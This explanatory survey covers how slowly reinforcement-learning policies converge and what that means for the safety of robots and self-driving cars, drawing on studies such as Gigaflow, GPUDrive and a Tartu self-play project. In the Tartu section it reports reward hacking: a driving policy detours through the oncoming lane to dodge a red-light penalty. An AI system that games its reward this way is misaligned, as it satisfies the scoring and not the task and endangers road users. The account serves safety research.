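# Slow policy convergence in reinforcement learning and the safety of autonomous robots and vehicles

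## What convergence means and how it bears on safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that depends on what happened, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Researchers use it to make robots walk and to train driving controllers for cars. Most controllers are now neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For such networks, there is usually no proof that the parameters will ever settle, and in practice training may take a very long time or go wrong. This matters to anyone who has to vouch for a robot or a vehicle, because a test result may no longer apply if the controller has changed since the test. It is easy to confuse the question of where training would end if it continued with the question of how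 safe the current controller is.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a lobby to a charging dock while people walk about. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: where the robot, the dock and the people are, and how fast they are moving. The robot's sensors usually detect only part of it. An *action* is a choice of speed and steering, made perhaps ten times a second. The designer sets the *reward*, for instance 100 points for reaching the dock, minus one point for every second the trip takes, and a large deduction for hitting someone.

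The total reward collected in one run is the *return*. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as one happening now. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the robot follows its current policy from there. The *Q-function* gives the same for a state and a particular next action. The *advantage* is the Q-function minus the value function, and it measures how much better that action is than the policy's usual behavior. Control engineering has counterparts to all of these. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains, it uses costs instead of rewards and has traditionally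 put stability before optimality.

A robot that always did what currently looked best would never find out whether something else was better. Training therefore adds randomness to the robot's actions, called *exploration noise*. Developers often switch the noise off after training, so the policy they test differs slightly from the one that gathered the data.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is one of the most widely used algorithms. It repeats a short loop:

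1. The robot, or many simulated copies of it, follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records states, actions and rewards.
2. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each recorded action by comparing what followed with what a second, learned function had predicted. Suppose braking for a crossing pedestrian turned out better than predicted. Its advantage is then positive.
3. The algorithm changes the policy so that actions with positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, going over the same data several times.
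4. It throws the data away and starts again with the new policy.

PPO discourages large changes to the policy in a single update, because the advantages come from data that the old policy collected and are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. It computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy braked with probability 0.30, the new one can still go above 0.36, but the formula gives no further credit for doing so. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the unclipped version averaged −0.39. The unclipped average was negative because of one task, a running two-legged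 "cheetah", on which the policy ended up far worse than random. Clipping therefore reduces destructive updates in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that each update improves the policy.

Q-learning, in its simplest form, instead keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it moves that entry a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy picks the action with the highest entry, except when exploring. Convergence proofs exist for the tabular form, but Vernade and colleagues note that they typically require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. In the lobby, that would include accelerating towards a person one metre away. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. Soft actor-critic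 (SAC), a common choice for robots, trains a policy network alongside a learned Q-function.

### What it is that settles

Practitioners commonly say that a run "has converged" when the learning curve, the plot of return against training time, levels off. This describes performance, but convergence could also mean that the parameters stop changing, or that the behaviour does, so that the robot would choose the same action in the same situation tomorrow as today. If the parameters stay fixed, so does the behaviour, and in an unchanging environment so does the performance. However, performance can level off while the behaviour is still changing, and the behaviour can stay the same while the parameters change.

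In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) made the distinction between behaviour and performance exact. They consider learners with finite memory and count everything inside the learner (weights, stored data, update rules) as its internal state. They measure behaviour by the number of internal states the smallest machine would need to reproduce everything the learner will do from time t onwards. Early in training, this machine has to reproduce the learning as well as the driving. Later it may need only the finished rule. The number can never rise, and behaviour has converged once it stops falling. They measure performance by the *distortion* from time t, which is the largest gap in future performance between two occasions on which the learner is in the same internal state. Performance has converged when the distortion stops falling. They prove that either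 kind of convergence can happen before the other.

The definitions are weaker than they sound, because every finite learner's behaviour eventually converges in this sense. The number of states is a whole number that never rises, so it must eventually stop falling. A robot that alternated forever between passing people on the left and on the right would count as converged, since a small machine can reproduce the alternation. The definitions don't establish when a robot will converge, what it will do afterwards, or whether that behaviour will be any good.

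*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) shows how much behaviour can change while performance stays the same. It trained Q-learning networks on Atari video games and counted the share of states in which the preferred action changed after one update. The share was around 10%, and it was still about 5% late in training, when the score no longer moved. More than 50 practitioners were asked beforehand how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and their median answer was 1,000, when the true figure was one. Video games have a handful of discrete actions, and the behaviour of a network that steers a robot by continuous torques may not change at the same rate. But a flat learning curve is poor evidence that behaviour has stopped changing.

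Training can fail to produce a good, settled policy in several ways, and more training remedies only one of them, slow learning. In that case, the lobby robot has fewer collisions every week, but the budget runs out before the number is acceptable. Learning may also oscillate. For example, a cautious policy gathers no experience of close passes, so its estimates of them become inaccurate and it becomes riskier, until collisions make it cautious again. Or training may settle on a bad policy. A robot that has learned to stay parked has a flat learning curve and no collisions, but it is useless. Vernade and colleagues warn that the updates in common actor-critic methods, the family SAC belongs to, can diverge or converge to suboptimal solutions.

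### Steady learning and steady motion

Control engineers use "convergence" to describe the motion of the machine instead. A controller is *stable* around a target if a machine that starts near the target stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the machine also returns to the target. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the machine moves, like the height of a marble rolling down to the bottom of a bowl.

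A machine's motion can be well-behaved even when its controller's parameters do not converge. In model-reference adaptive control, a classical method, the controller compares the machine with an idealized model and keeps adjusting its own parameters to reduce the difference. Under suitable assumptions this tracking error goes to zero, but Vernade and colleagues point out that the parameters need not converge.

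Conversely, a policy can produce chaotic motion even after training has ended. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) examined trained policies for simulated walkers and humanoids. Their SAC policy for a walking humanoid collected an average reward of about 920 over 1,000 steps, which is a good score. When they shifted its starting state by 0.0001 units, the new trajectories soon bore little resemblance to the old, and in one of the runs they show, the humanoid fell over. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures this sensitivity: small differences grow roughly like e^(λt). For this policy λ was 0.19. If that is the rate per control step, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 50 steps. The policy's parameters were fixed throughout, so continued learning did not cause the chaos. Young and Pugeault attribute it to the reward, which constrained only the height, angle and speed of the torso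 and left the rest of the body free. When they trained the policy further to follow one of its own best trajectories, λ fell to 0.0034 and the reward rose slightly.

A low exponent doesn't mean that a policy is competent either. PPO policies on the same humanoid had an exponent of about 0.012 and a reward of 28, because they had hardly learned to walk. For the lobby robot, chaotic motion means that a safe run from one starting point is only weak evidence that a run starting a millimetre to the left will also be safe.

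### Three routes to harm

Unsettled learning does no damage inside a simulator. It can reach people in three ways.

Slow convergence affects safety most directly when training happens on the real machine, because the robot spends longer acting on bad early policies, with exploration noise added. Standard algorithms aim for a good final policy and ignore what happens during training. Vernade and colleagues caution that even safety terms written into the reward can be violated during learning. In their own SAC example, a simulated cheetah needed about 200,000 steps before it could run. At ten decisions a second, a robot in a lobby would need about five and a half hours of practice around people to take that many steps.

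More commonly, developers train in simulation, stop, and release the result as a frozen policy. The policy no longer changes after that, so safety depends on which one they froze. If behaviour was still changing, stopping a few updates earlier would have produced a different policy. Retraining does not reproduce the same policy either. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stress that separate runs of one algorithm can reach similar returns with different behaviour and different ways of failing, which makes safety validation unreliable when developers change something and train again. A safety test therefore applies only to the particular set of parameters tested, not to the training method that produced them. A frozen policy also can't learn to handle later changes in the robot. Vernade and colleagues trained their cheetah policy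 until its performance levelled off, then froze it. Performance dropped drastically when they halved the friction-like damping in the joints, as lubrication might.

That is the argument for the remaining route, which is to let a system keep learning in service. Full convergence is undesirable here, because a policy that has settled for good cannot adapt. The network has to keep its *plasticity*, which *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes as the ability to go on adapting to new data. Standard networks tend to lose it. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot for 400 million steps with PPO and the usual optimizer, Adam, changing the friction of the ground every 20 million steps over a hundredfold range. The robot did very well after each change at first,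 but its performance later collapsed and it finished with an average return below zero. McCutcheon and colleagues define a *policy collapse* as a drop of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak that lasts at least 4 million steps. In this task, 8,000 points is roughly the difference between good running and the worst possible score. With the threshold at 4,000 points, more than 40% of the runs with plain Adam collapsed. Their own method, which moves little-used neurons part of the way back towards their starting values, had no collapse in 15 runs. These results come from simulation, under deliberately harsh changes, but an operator relying on a long record of good performance would have had no warning of the collapse.

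### A high return with too many collisions

Return is what training maximizes, and it is tempting to read a high return as a sign of safety. Suppose the lobby robot gets 100 points for reaching the dock, loses one point per second under way and loses 200 for a collision, which ends the run. Leave discounting aside and compare two policies:

| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the dock | 30 s | 10 s |
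| Return of a successful run | 70 | 90 |
| Runs that end in a collision | none | 2% |
| Return of a run with a collision after 5 s | – | −205 |
| Average return | 70 | 84.1 |

The fast policy scores much higher, but at 100 trips a day it hits two people a day. Training that worked perfectly would still settle on it. A penalty above 905 points would reverse the order, but if the fast policy collided only once in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 200,000. With any finite penalty, enough saved time can outweigh a collision. Constrained problems, which cap the expected number of collisions separately, are one attempt to avoid this trade-off.

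Published reward functions for self-driving cars have had the same defect in a more extreme form. Knox, Allievi and colleagues checked them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) by finding the indifference point, the success probability p at which setting out is worth as much as staying parked. This p satisfies G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1−p)·G(crash), where G is the return. If parking scores 0, the lobby rewards give p ≈ 0.69, so driving fast has a higher expected return than staying parked even when 30% of trips end in a collision. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. None of the nine required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old, although one came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies.

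Researchers keep collision penalties low because, with a severe penalty, a policy that crashes constantly early in training may learn never to move and stay stuck there. Knox and colleagues respond that researchers can instead start from a better initial policy, or begin with a mild penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. They also found that most of the papers they studied closely for added "hint" rewards did not compare policies by return. When a learned driver in those papers crashes often, it is therefore hard to tell whether training fell short of the best policy under the reward or the reward itself favors a policy that crashes often.

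## Collision rates during training in simulated robots and cars

Researchers can only tell whether a learned driver crashes because of its reward or its training if safe behaviour clearly earns the most reward. Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, built a task that meets this condition and is about as easy as a collision problem can be. A standard algorithm still approached safe behaviour very slowly, and in some runs apparently not at all. Other researchers have since trained simulated cars for up to 25,000 times as many steps. These cars drive far better, but some of their remaining collisions have little to do with the length of training.

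### A point robot among moving obstacles

The robot is a point on a flat floor. Its policy picks a velocity of up to 2 m/s ten times a second, and the robot moves at that velocity immediately because it has no inertia. Its destination is the centre of a square three metres wide. Up to three round obstacles, each a metre across, cross the same square towards random destinations at no more than 1 m/s. The robot has no information about where they will go next, but it is faster and more agile than the obstacles, and looking one or two seconds ahead should be enough to avoid them.

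At each step the robot receives

r = −‖p − g‖ − 500 Σ cᵢ

where p is its position, g is the destination and cᵢ is how deeply it overlaps obstacle i, from 0 for no contact to 1 for complete overlap. Waiting a metre from the destination costs one point per step. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Andersson and Doherty used, waiting there forever costs 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 points, while overlapping an obstacle by 20% costs 100 points in a single step. Backing away is therefore much cheaper than a hard collision. A light touch could still pay, and Andersson and Doherty expected some of those. But a policy that rams obstacles has not found the best behaviour under its reward.

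They chose this task because the usual tests for learned robot controllers were hard only in that they involved complicated legged bodies. Little varied from one run to the next, and nothing moved at random. When the start is fixed and nothing is random, the best policy amounts to one trajectory that the robot repeats. A robot among people, however, needs a good response to every arrangement of people that might arise.

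Andersson and Doherty trained the robot with PPO in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. In the baseline, the obstacles stayed still and the robot started from nearly the same spot each time, and half a million training steps were enough. When the obstacles moved and the starting positions varied, learning took at least ten times as much experience. The learning curve looked flat after 5 million steps, which would be nearly six days of continuous operation on a real robot. Yet even with exploration noise switched off, the robot sometimes drove into an obstacle for no apparent reason.

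The curve looked flat because its vertical axis covered 5,000 points of reward, too wide a range to show the effect of rare collisions. An episode lasts 128 steps, or 12.8 seconds. If one episode in 30 contains a collision with a 100-point penalty, the average reward falls by only about three points.

Andersson and Doherty continued training to 40 million steps and plotted reward on a logarithmic axis. Some runs seemed stuck, and others were still improving very slowly. Hard collisions, which they defined as overlaps of more than 20%, still happened once every 5 to 10 minutes. A physical robot would need about 46 days of non-stop practice to take 40 million steps. Runs of up to 120 million steps (139 days) with more conservative settings improved the collision rate only slightly.

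### Exploration noise and a bad minimum

To look for causes, Andersson and Doherty simplified the task further. In one experiment, the robot moves along a line and a stationary obstacle covers its destination. The robot loses 100 points if it touches the obstacle, so it should stop just short. The best policy has no randomness, since a random move near the obstacle can cause a collision. PPO normally adjusts its exploration noise during training, and the noise should shrink to zero as the policy approaches the optimum. Andersson and Doherty had noticed that PPO seemed to reduce the noise less readily in unpredictable environments. To investigate, they held the noise fixed at a standard deviation of either 1 or 0.1.

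When the robot moved exactly as commanded, the noise level had little effect on the speed of learning, and low noise allowed a higher reward. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, low noise made learning much slower. This is probably because low noise makes the actions nearly identical, so the disturbances cause most of the difference in outcome and PPO needs many more samples to identify which action helped. The robot needs low noise to be safe near the obstacle, but low noise slows the learning that remains. A policy that still had noise when training stopped may not have finished learning, even if developers switch the noise off afterwards.

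The other experiment concerned a local minimum, a behaviour that every small change makes worse even though a very different behaviour would be much better. A robot may face one when an obstacle stands between it and its destination, because it has to move away from the destination to get round the obstacle. Andersson and Doherty placed the robot near such a trap and gave it a long planning horizon and a large, fixed amount of exploration noise. In four of five runs, training settled on the bad behaviour. Among stationary obstacles, a robot that behaves this way gets stuck, but among moving ones it may be stuck in the path of something coming towards it. More noise helps only up to a point, because the motors limit how far any random action can move the robot.

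These results come from one algorithm on toy tasks. Three obstacles cover about a quarter of the floor, so the rate of one collision every 5 to 10 minutes does not predict how often a robot would collide in a lobby. Andersson and Doherty tuned the settings extensively but not exhaustively, and they acknowledge that PPO might converge on this task after a full search over four interacting parameters. Their small experiments show that noise and local minima can each cause trouble, but not how many of the collisions in the full task each one caused. Their evidence that a safe policy exists is indirect, since it comes from neural networks trained by imitation, which had already produced safe policies on harder versions of the problem.

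They conclude that convergence matters for staying within safety limits and that, even without a proof, "asymptotic performance can still be measured empirically". Their data support a weaker claim. Some runs were still improving at 40 million steps, so the collision rates measured then were those of policies that had not yet converged. To estimate the asymptotic rates for those runs, they would have had to extrapolate the curves, which requires assumptions about their shape.

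### Billions of steps of simulated driving

Self-play has made much longer training practical for cars. Every car in the simulator follows a copy of the same policy, so a scene with 50 cars yields 50 cars' worth of experience, and the surrounding cars drive better as the policy improves. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used PPO this way in GPUDrive, a fast simulator that recreates street layouts and starting positions from nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each car has to reach the place where the same car ended up in the recording.

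After a billion steps, or about three years of driving, an average of 0.38% of the cars in a training scene collided. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 0.44% collided, so the policy had not simply memorized its training scenes. Results were still improving, though more slowly, in the last four hours of a 24-hour run.

The collision rate of less than half a percent covers only nine seconds of driving and includes many cars that start beside their goals and only need to stay put. Without those cars, the rate was 0.5%, or about one crash in every 30 minutes of driving. Nearly 9% of the test scenes contained at least one failure, such as a collision, a car leaving the road or a missed goal. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of cars that reached them fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes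 brought the share back to 100%. The policy could evidently learn the manoeuvre but had rarely needed it in the original training scenes.

The reward could also favor collisions. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision, after which it could keep driving. A car that hit another once and then reached its goal therefore scored 0.25, while a car that stayed safely where it was scored 0. Knox and colleagues found the same defect in earlier driving rewards, and longer training doesn't correct it.

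Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained at a much larger scale with Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They used PPO to train one policy for a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving. The run took under ten days on eight graphics processors and cost less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million km.

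They also varied the traffic. Each road user received its own random reward weights, so some had almost no penalty for collisions and a few would drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments.

Different skills took very different amounts of practice. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one:

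| Training steps | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get past |
| 5 billion | Merging appears, but cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All cars get past reliably, without incidents |

The step count in the first row is already two and a half times the point robot's 40 million. A harder test, in which road closures force three streams of traffic together without traffic lights, took a trillion steps to master. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that many such skills needed between 90 million and 1.6 billion km of practice.

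They also tracked the policy's scores on three public driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. A chart marks where each score passed the previous record and where it levelled off, but they don't give the exact distances at which the scores levelled off. These points differ between benchmarks, so the policy did not converge at a single moment. A plateau may also reflect the limits of the benchmark. In CARLA, for example, pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to anyone caused 20% of the recorded infractions.

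The training algorithm can also cause a plateau. Late in training, most of the data come from ordinary driving that goes as predicted, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded every step whose advantage was smaller than 1% of a running average of the largest ones. This removed about 80% of the data and made training 2.3 times faster. In shorter comparison runs, the version without this filter levelled off substantially lower on one of the CARLA tests. Someone who saw only the unfiltered curve might have mistaken that level for the network's limit.

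### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long-running test, the finished Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. That is a large improvement on one crash every 30 minutes. It is also over three times the distance human drivers in the United States cover per police-reported crash, although the two figures count different kinds of events.

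However, the test conditions were much easier than those in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used regular traffic lights and set all 50 road users in each world to drive cautiously. All were the size of cars or vans, so there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of the 3.3 in training, and its observations showed vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which added a safety margin. These settings are sensible for a reliable traffic simulator, but the 3 million km result covers only traffic in which the same cautious policy drove every vehicle.

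On public benchmarks, the same policy drove among other kinds of traffic. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that none was the policy's fault. In nine, the scenario started in an impossible state or sensor errors made a road user appear inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle broke a traffic-light rule.

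In the Waymax simulator, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The paper attributes 55.6% of them to the simple rule-based program that drove the other cars, which sometimes swerved straight into the policy's car. In another 41.7%, the scenario began with a collision already under way. The paper considers the remaining five collisions (2.7%) avoidable and the policy's fault.

The sorting greatly changes the collision rate. Each Waymax scenario lasts eight seconds, so the whole test covers about 98 hours of driving. Counting every collision gives one every 31 minutes, and counting only the five gives one every 20 hours. Much of the sorting is hard to dispute, because no driver can avoid a collision that has already happened when the scenario starts. Whether a better driver could have dodged a swerving car is more a matter of judgement, and the developers were judging their own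 policy. They did publish videos of every reported infraction, so others can check. Even 20 hours is far short of 17.5 years, but both figures come from the same policy, and the difference comes from the traffic and the test conditions.

At such low failure rates, errors in the simulator start to matter too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare bugs came to dominate the recorded collisions and road departures. Some road maps, for instance, had gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes, and a car could register as off the road when it crossed one. The developers repeatedly trained policies to a very high standard, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs they found, which improved both the training and the benchmark scores. A simulated failure rate this low therefore partly measures how well the developers have debugged the simulator.

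### Traffic that consists of copies

Self-play rewards any convention that copies of a policy share, whether or not people share it. Two copies that both swerve left when they meet will pass each other safely every time, but they may collide with a person who expects to pass on the other side. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on anchoring self-play to human driving, describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It cautions that policies trained only to maximize reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

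In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by plain self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The policy had a collision rate of 1.0% when driving among copies of itself. When every other road user instead repeated a recorded human movement, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes.

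Next they trained a separate network to imitate just 30 minutes of human driving, then repeated the self-play with an added penalty for actions to which this network assigned a low probability. The collision rate among copies fell to 0.2%. The at-fault rate in human traffic fell to 0.7%, about a third of what it had been after 63 years of simulated practice without the penalty. However, the policy left the road in 1.4% of the human-traffic scenes, up from 0.6%.

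The remaining collisions were also milder. Among the plain policy's at-fault collisions, 23.3% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the human data, the share was 2.0%. This may be partly because the plain policy drove very fast, finishing its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the other. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) attribute the speed to discounting, which makes a goal worth more the sooner the car reaches it. A policy that had fully converged under a discounted reward would still drive fast.

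They also trained policies directly against the recorded traffic. Those policies collided in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves, a higher rate than that of the policies trained by self-play with human data. A low collision rate therefore depends partly on testing a policy in the kind of traffic it trained in. Recorded drivers are also an imperfect stand-in for people, because they never brake to avoid the tested car and may hit it from behind. On 200 especially difficult scenes, even the self-play policies with human data had at-fault collision rates of 2.1 to 2.8%, though some of those collisions may have been physically unavoidable.

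### What went wrong in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's general approach but trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They compared two network designs, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One, Deep Sets, summarizes everything nearby in a single fixed-size list of numbers. The other, a transformer, can relate each nearby object to every other.

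Both fell well short of Gigaflow. On the standard CARLA test routes, where 100 is a perfect score, they scored 30 and 29 against Gigaflow's 93. The Waymax results fit into a rough comparison with the earlier experiments, with collision rates converted into driving time:

| Policy | Simulated practice | Traffic in the test | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 46 days | Random obstacles | 5–10 minutes (hard collisions) |
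| GPUDrive, 2025 | About 3 years | Copies | About 30 minutes |
| Tartu, transformer | 57 years | Rule-based cars | 6 minutes |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 630 years | Rule-based cars | 3 minutes |
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | Rule-based cars | 31 minutes (20 hours if at fault) |
| Gigaflow | 9,500 years | Cautious copies | 17.5 years (including road departures) |

The tasks and definitions differ too much to rank all the policies, but the three that drove among rule-based cars were all tested in Waymax. The Tartu transformer collided half as often there as the Deep Sets network, with less than a tenth of the training experience, so the amount of experience alone doesn't determine the collision rate.

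Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures. Their simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering an intersection and penalised cars for crossing the line while it was red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing into that lane, pass the end of the line and drive on without a penalty. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. In most of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their simulator did not.

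More training would not remove the detour through the oncoming lane, because the detour scores higher than waiting under this reward. A better-trained policy might take it more reliably. But the flaw in the reward may not be the whole explanation. As far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in a very similar way, yet its policy hardly ever ran a red light.

The developers did not penalize cars for driving past stop or yield signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. They hoped that cars would learn to give way in order to avoid collisions. The cars learned to avoid each other, but not by following the rule. In 63 test scenes, two cars driven by copies of the policy approached a junction on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes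 the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car went first in only one scene. A human driver on the main road would not expect to have to yield, and some of the policy's failures in CARLA fit that pattern. In 14% of 117 stop-sign violations, the policy did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

In the training data, each car's safety also seemed to depend on the other cars. As in Gigaflow, the collision penalty varied at random from car to car. Cars whose penalty weight was in the lowest tenth of the range took part in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of all pairs of cars would include one. When one car had a low penalty, the other car's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision is a joint effort, which limits what one careful driver can do.

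Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator followed fixed paths and didn't react to cars. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, the policy usually passed behind them, but in 15% of scenes it drove across in front. Sisask and colleagues judge the collision rates too high for real roads and propose larger-scale training and more explicit rewards for obeying traffic rules. Their policies differed from Gigaflow's in size, maps, training and several other details, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

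### What the simulators leave out

A longer run in the same simulator gives a better policy for that simulator and, with enough testing, a more precise estimate of the policy's failure rate there, but no information about events the simulator doesn't contain. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, notes that all road users in Gigaflow move according to the same model of a steered vehicle. A Gigaflow pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and can't step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of moving, rewards and goals. This removes that limitation, but its pedestrians still learn to walk from a reward that someone designed.

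Most of these policies also receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly from the simulator, while a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. Gigaflow added some noise and limited how many road users a policy could see during training, but its developers largely left perception out. The Tartu policies assume perfect observation. On real roads, walls hide pedestrians and detectors make mistakes, so a policy that brakes perfectly for every detected pedestrian can still hit an undetected one.

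In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tried to use images in self-play. Training large networks directly on images by trial and error needed too much computation, so they first trained a small teacher policy by reinforcement learning on exact positions. They then trained a larger network to imitate the teacher using only simple rendered images, in which cars and people are plain boxes. Finally, they adapted the network's image-processing part to real camera data.

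Rowe and colleagues tested the policy in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. It covered 50.1% of each route on average, and its driving score was 38.5, slightly above the 38.1 of the best competitor trained on human driving. In the most difficult category, it scored 21.6. Rowe and colleagues report that performance kept rising in proportion to the amount of self-play, so the policy had probably not reached its limit. However, its route coverage was well below the 97 to 99% that Gigaflow's policy achieved in CARLA, a different simulator that gave the policy the location of everything in the scene.

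## What mathematics proves about convergence

A convergence theorem describes the policy that training would approach if it continued forever, provided that the theorem's assumptions hold, whereas simulation experiments measure the policy at the point where its developers stopped training. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms reach the best possible policy on small problems, although this can take an extremely long time. The theorems about PPO establish much less. Small counterexamples show that when a neural network or another approximation replaces the table of values, estimates can grow without limit, and a policy can alternate forever between two routes or reliably settle on the worse one.

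### Q-learning with a table

The classic positive result, which Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) recall in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, is that tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-function. Besides endless exploration of every state and action, this requires a learning rate α that shrinks at the right speed. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual conditions:

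Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞

The rate αₜ = 1/t satisfies both conditions. The rates add up to infinity, so the learner can correct any starting guess, and their squares have a finite sum, so the accumulated effect of chance outcomes dies away. A fixed rate such as 0.1 violates the condition on the squares, so the entries keep fluctuating in a noisy environment.

The proof depends on discounting. Suppose every entry in the table is wrong by at most 100 points. Each update multiplies the estimated value of the next state by the discount factor γ, so if γ is 0.99, the update's target is wrong by at most 99 points on average. After enough updates to every entry, the largest error falls to about 99 points, then about 98, and so on towards zero. This argument assumes that each update changes only one entry.

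The *greedy* policy, which always picks the action with the highest entry, is the one that becomes optimal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) proves that, for problems of reaching a goal, this policy is exactly optimal from some moment on, but the proof doesn't establish when. The policy the robot runs during training never becomes optimal if it keeps exploring at a fixed rate. A lobby robot that makes ten decisions a second and picks a random action 5% of the time makes one random move every two seconds, on average, for as long as it learns.

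### Policy gradients and the length of the wait

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, a table holds a number θ(s, a) for each state s and action a. In state s, a *softmax* policy picks action a with probability proportional to e^θ(s, a). Each iteration moves all the numbers a small step, of size η, along the *gradient*, the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

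Agarwal and colleagues proved that, if the method can compute the gradient exactly, it converges to the best policy rather than stopping at a local peak, even though the return can have a complicated shape as a function of these numbers. Mei and colleagues then proved that the remaining shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. But their bound contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the lowest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state at any time during training. If p falls to one in a million, this factor is a trillion.

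Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the wait really can be extreme. They constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and rewards between −1 and 1. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations. Here |S| is the number of states, and 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. Li and colleagues left the positive constants c₁ and c₂ unspecified, so the formula gives no number of iterations for any particular robot. It does show how the wait grows: the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent.

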